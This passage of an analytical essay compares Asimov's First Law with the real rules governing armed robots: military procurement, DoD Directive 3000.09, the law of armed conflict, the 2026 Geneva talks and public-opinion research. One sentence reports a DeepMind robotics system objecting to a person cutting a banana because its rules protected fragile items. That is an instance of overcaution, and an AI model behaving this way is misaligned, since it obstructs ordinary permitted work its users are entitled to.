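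Clarke makes a more general argument, which technical advances don't fully answer. He concludes that Asimov's stories disprove their own premise, and that nobody can dependably keep robots in check by writing rules for them to follow. The stories are weak evidence for this, since Asimov wrote them to make the Laws fail. Clarke is more convincing on why the Laws fail. Words such as "harm" are vague, orders conflict, and any short list of rules leaves a great deal to judgement. Google DeepMind's system, for example, objected to someone cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. But many rules that work badly still bind people, so Clarke's argument, if correct, is a reason not to rely on the First Law but doesn't show that it never applied.

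### What military buyers want

Singer's best argument is that customers who arm a Reaper drone with a Hellfire missile want it to harm people. "That is the very point!" he writes. Sawyer had argued in 1991 that the military funded so much AI and robotics research that a general law against harming humans would never emerge. He didn't expect civilian firms to do much better, and cited the tobacco, car and nuclear industries, which had resisted safeguards.

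Sawyer returned to the subject in a 2007 editorial for the journal *Science*. *Robot Ethics* opens with an American drone bombing two people in Iraq that September because they seemed to be planting explosives. Governments in Asia were by then drafting rules for robots, and the United States was not. Sawyer suggests that this may be because so many American robots are built for the military and meant to harm people. He offers no further evidence, but little is needed to explain why weapons programmes in particular ignored the First Law.

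Singer overstates the point when he says the military wants "the very opposite of Asimov's laws". One of his examples is that armies want robots they can send to be destroyed, so a robot with a survival instinct would be useless to them. But Asimov ranked self-preservation below obedience, so a robot under his Laws would normally go where a soldier sent it.

Armies also want limits on whom their robots kill. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a report by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who set out to design a machine "capable of the ethical use of lethal force". Arkin described his first steps as very preliminary. The US Office of Naval Research later gave a group of universities $7.5 million to study how robots might reason about right and wrong. In WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, Paul Bello of that office points to the rules of engagement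 and international humanitarian law as explicit rules that are already available. In effect, these projects rewrite the First Law so that a military robot may kill some people but not others.

In 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called ASIMOV, short for "Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values". Its researchers are developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system would be to handle it. They aren't building weapons, and they use the Defense Department's own policy on responsible AI as their guide. The programme takes its name from Asimov, and perhaps the general idea that a robot's ethics should be tested, but it doesn't require anyone to follow the First Law.

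The Ukrainian drone maker The Fourth Law is an odder case. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*, which is drawn from a company release, says that the name refers to Asimov's Three Laws and hints at "a necessary Fourth". Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* gives nearly the same explanation, which suggests that the company supplied it. Resilience Media's *The Fourth Law* traces the name to a law Asimov added later, which it interprets as allowing robots to do harm to save humanity.

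If that is the intended meaning, the product doesn't fit it. The company's module takes over a drone for the last 500 metres, after a pilot has chosen the target, and makes no judgement about humanity. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder, used to make cameras that throw treats to pets, and says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that he now makes "cameras that fling explosives at people who came to occupy our land". He compares the technology to fire and steel, and says that a human decides how to use it. He obviously knows about the First Law, and it has not stopped him from building weapons. More than 200 drone manufacturers use technology from The Fourth Law and its sister firm, according to Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026).

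### Codes and standards for robot makers

Several official and professional documents have borrowed from Asimov's Laws. In 2007 South Korea announced a Robot Ethics Charter, and press reports said that it would probably follow them. Sawyer wrote that November that the ministry of commerce had "established" the charter, which is probably too strong, since the earlier reports describe a plan. He describes it as ethical guidelines for a time when service robots are part of daily life. It didn't bind weapons makers. In 2006 Samsung had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun for South Korea's border with the North.

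Robin Murphy and David Woods, whom Broadmoor criticised, proposed replacement laws in 2009. As Hsu explains in *Science Fiction’s Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*, their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system around it meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles and to take certain orders from only a limited number of them. This answers another of Singer's complaints, that under Asimov's Laws Osama bin Laden could have given orders to an American robot. The third lets a robot protect itself as long as a human can smoothly take back control.

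Murphy worried about colleagues from the software world who "don't realize that they're responsible" for what they make. Her laws make no exception for weapons, but they would allow an armed robot that met the standards. They are only a proposal, and no one has to obey them.

Two British research councils came closer to Asimov's wording at a workshop in 2010. Under the first of their five principles, robots should not be designed "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except for national security. Since armies are the main customers for such robots, the exception covers most of what the rule would otherwise forbid. The principles were advice to designers and users and had no legal force.

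In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose civil-law rules for robots. In the preamble, Parliament named Asimov's Laws and said they must be regarded as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, because the Laws can't be converted into machine code. This official text therefore applies the First Law to designers, but resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and this one dealt with matters such as liability for damage, not weapons.

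The rules that manufacturers do have to follow mostly exclude weapons, so the detailed safety rules that can apply to a robot that helps someone out of bed don't apply to an armed drone built for an army. The EU's machinery directive of 2006 excludes weapons, along with machinery built specially for military or police use. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and its 2014 edition doesn't cover military or flying robots.

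In 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, and five other companies promised not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots or help others do so. This promise is closer to the First Law than anything in the European legislation, because the designers themselves committed not to let their machines hurt people. But the companies wrote that they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

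## Which rules do govern armed robots, and would a First Law be better?

European product-safety law excludes weapons, but in a war every attack must still comply with the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customs that govern whom and what an army may attack, and how. This applies whether the attacker uses a rifle, a Reaper or a drone that picks its own targets. Unlike the First Law, these rules apply to people and states, including the officer who launches a drone, rather than to the drone itself.

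Much of the detail is in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at enemy fighters and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality allows an attack on a lawful target even if it may kill civilians nearby, unless the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Planners must also take precautions by doing what is feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and canceling the attack if they learn they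 were wrong. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

The supply truck with the sleeping driver is an easy case under these rules. The truck is a military object, and the driver, if he is a soldier, is a lawful target even while he sleeps. An autonomous drone makes the rules harder to follow, because the officer has to satisfy them at launch, when nobody has seen the truck yet and it may turn out to be parked beside a school. The Protocol doesn't ban such a launch. But the officer can hardly comply without limiting where the drone searches, for how long and for what, because looser limits mean that less has been checked before launch.

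### The Pentagon's directive

American weapons designers also have to follow the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. When it came out, Breaking Defense quoted a summary saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

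The directive mainly requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use in the field. Supervised systems that defend a ship or a base, such as the Phalanx, can skip this review, but only if they select objects as targets. A weapon that selects people as targets must go through it. This is probably the closest American policy comes to the First Law, but it requires only official approval.

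The 2023 wording may already be out of date, since an update was due by 3 September 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a Washington think tank analysis, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June that ordered the update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum aims in part to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions.

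### Two more years in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries are discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and adds a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, and campaigners hoped they would do the same with autonomous weapons.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished in the early hours of 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), gives the terms from the final document. An expert group will meet for ten days a year to draft an "instrument",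 and will then recommend whether it should be binding. The first session starts on 1 March 2027.

The wording got weaker overnight. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a text from about two in the morning that still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the final text supports the main point. The United States had proposed five years of work on nonbinding guidelines, arguing that states could revise them more easily as technology changed and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

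Most governments wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters halfway through the conference. In October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations, with only the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus against. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

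The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a significant step forward in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). "Significant" is generous, but the result is a step forward, because since 2023 the expert group had only had permission to collect elements of an instrument, and now it may write one.

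The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover weapons of this kind, so NPR went too far in concluding that they will remain "unregulated" for at least two years. In September the expert group had agreed on some ways to apply those rules. According to 日本時事新聞, they include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target, area and duration, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. The group also agreed that responsibility can't pass to a machine. It did not agree to ban weapons that target people or weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, the two bans the Red Cross most wants.

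### Four cases

Set beside these rules, the First Law is stricter almost everywhere.

| What the armed drone does | First Law | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes an enemy fighter | Forbidden | Normally lawful |
| Strikes a civilian | Forbidden | Forbidden if the civilian is the target; sometimes lawful as a side effect |
| Strikes a soldier who is surrendering | Forbidden | Forbidden |
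| Watches a civilian being attacked and does nothing | Forbidden if it could help | Usually lawful, with exceptions |

The First Law and the existing rules disagree most about enemy fighters. A working First Law would take armed robots away from both an invader and the country it invades, but both could still kill with infantry. A robot also couldn't obey the Law when a fighter is about to shoot somebody, because the first half forbids injuring him and the second half forbids letting him fire.

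The First Law has an advantage in protecting civilians because it doesn't require anyone to judge how many deaths are acceptable. Both sets of rules forbid deliberately attacking civilians, but the law of armed conflict accepts that some will die in attacks on military targets. It sets no number for how many deaths are too many, so two honest commanders can judge the same attack differently.

The First Law and the law of armed conflict both seem to protect a surrendering soldier, but the real law is much better designed for the case. The Protocol protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", stops fighting and doesn't try to escape. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone, whose pilots saw his gestures and led him to their lines. Software that only scores how much a shape resembles a person would have missed those gestures. Baley's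 wording of the First Law would excuse a drone running that software because it didn't know. The law of armed conflict applies instead to the people who launched it. If they knew that it couldn't recognise a surrender and sent it where soldiers were likely to give up, they are not excused, and the legal review should have caught the problem earlier.

A drone that watches an attack on civilians and does nothing breaks the First Law's inaction clause. The law of armed conflict has no general duty to rescue civilians from somebody else's attack, but it does impose narrower duties. Armies must search for the wounded after a fight, and a commander who knows that his own troops are attacking civilians and lets them continue can be guilty of a war crime. Whether anyone has a legal duty to act therefore depends on who the attacker is and who is watching the video. Often an armed drone can help only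 by shooting the attacker, which the First Law also forbids, so the inaction clause is less humane in practice than it sounds.

### Who decides to kill

People who use the First Law as a moral appeal could accept all of this and still say that armed robots ought to follow a rule like it. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots coalition, wants a narrower rule. It is calling for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, and against autonomous weapons that target people. Such a treaty would still let the Reaper's crew kill the truck driver, because humans would be making the decision. Asimov's Law would forbid a robot to harm him even if a human ordered it. The pacifist David Swanson would not be satisfied with either rule.

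Campaigners give practical reasons, such as the difficulty of telling a farmer with a tool from a fighter with a rifle, and the risk that nobody will answer for a mistake. They also object to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, however well the machine works. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

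Roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that better technology could save lives in war. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it doesn't need to fire first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It blocks the attack unless the robot's orders require it and no rule drawn from the law of armed conflict forbids it.

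Human Rights Watch replies that programmers can't write proportionality as a rule, because it means weighing lives against a military advantage that changes by the minute. It adds that soldiers' emotions also include pity, which sometimes stops them from shooting. Arkin doesn't claim that the technology is ready, and he has supported a moratorium until it is. His test is whether a robot would do better than human soldiers, whose own record is poor.

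Arkin's case is weakest where he compares real soldiers with a robot nobody has fielded. Nothing in the accounts of the autonomous killings reported in 2026 suggests that those drones had anything like a governor. The campaigners' argument from principle also has a gap. Artillery crews have killed people they never saw for more than a century, and it isn't obvious how a man in a truck benefits if a stranger, rather than a machine, picks out his vehicle on a screen. Perhaps the best answer is that the stranger could have decided not to attack, and that a court can question him afterwards.

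A country under attack has a more urgent argument for autonomous weapons. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, but it wouldn't stop a drone that can operate without that link. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. In January 2023 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. A ban on these drones would help Russia if Ukraine obeyed it and Russia didn't.

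Campaigners answer that the technology doesn't stay with the defender, and the Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is an example. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty, warned that criminals and other armed groups will be able to buy or build such weapons. The Red Cross proposal would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people but still let defenders use them, with restrictions, against objects such as incoming missiles. That is a reasonable compromise, but frightened governments might not keep to it. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because of Russia.

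### Do films make people oppose killer robots?

Public opinion has some legal weight, so campaigners cite polls. Under the Protocol's Martens clause, people not covered by a treaty remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55% of 1,000 Americans surveyed opposed fully autonomous weapons. Sceptics can reply that films such as *The Terminator* shaped the respondents' views.

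Kevin Young and Carpenter examined that suspicion in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on "killer robots". Americans who had seen more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger among heavy consumers of science fiction. This association doesn't show whether the films changed anyone's mind, because people who already distrust such machines may be more drawn to films about them going wrong.

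Other experiments suggest that opinion depends at least as much on what people think the weapons would do. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, found that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. In a later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the machine would make more mistakes than a human-operated weapon. They found limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition. Much of the public therefore seems to disagree with campaigners who say that no improvement in accuracy would matter.
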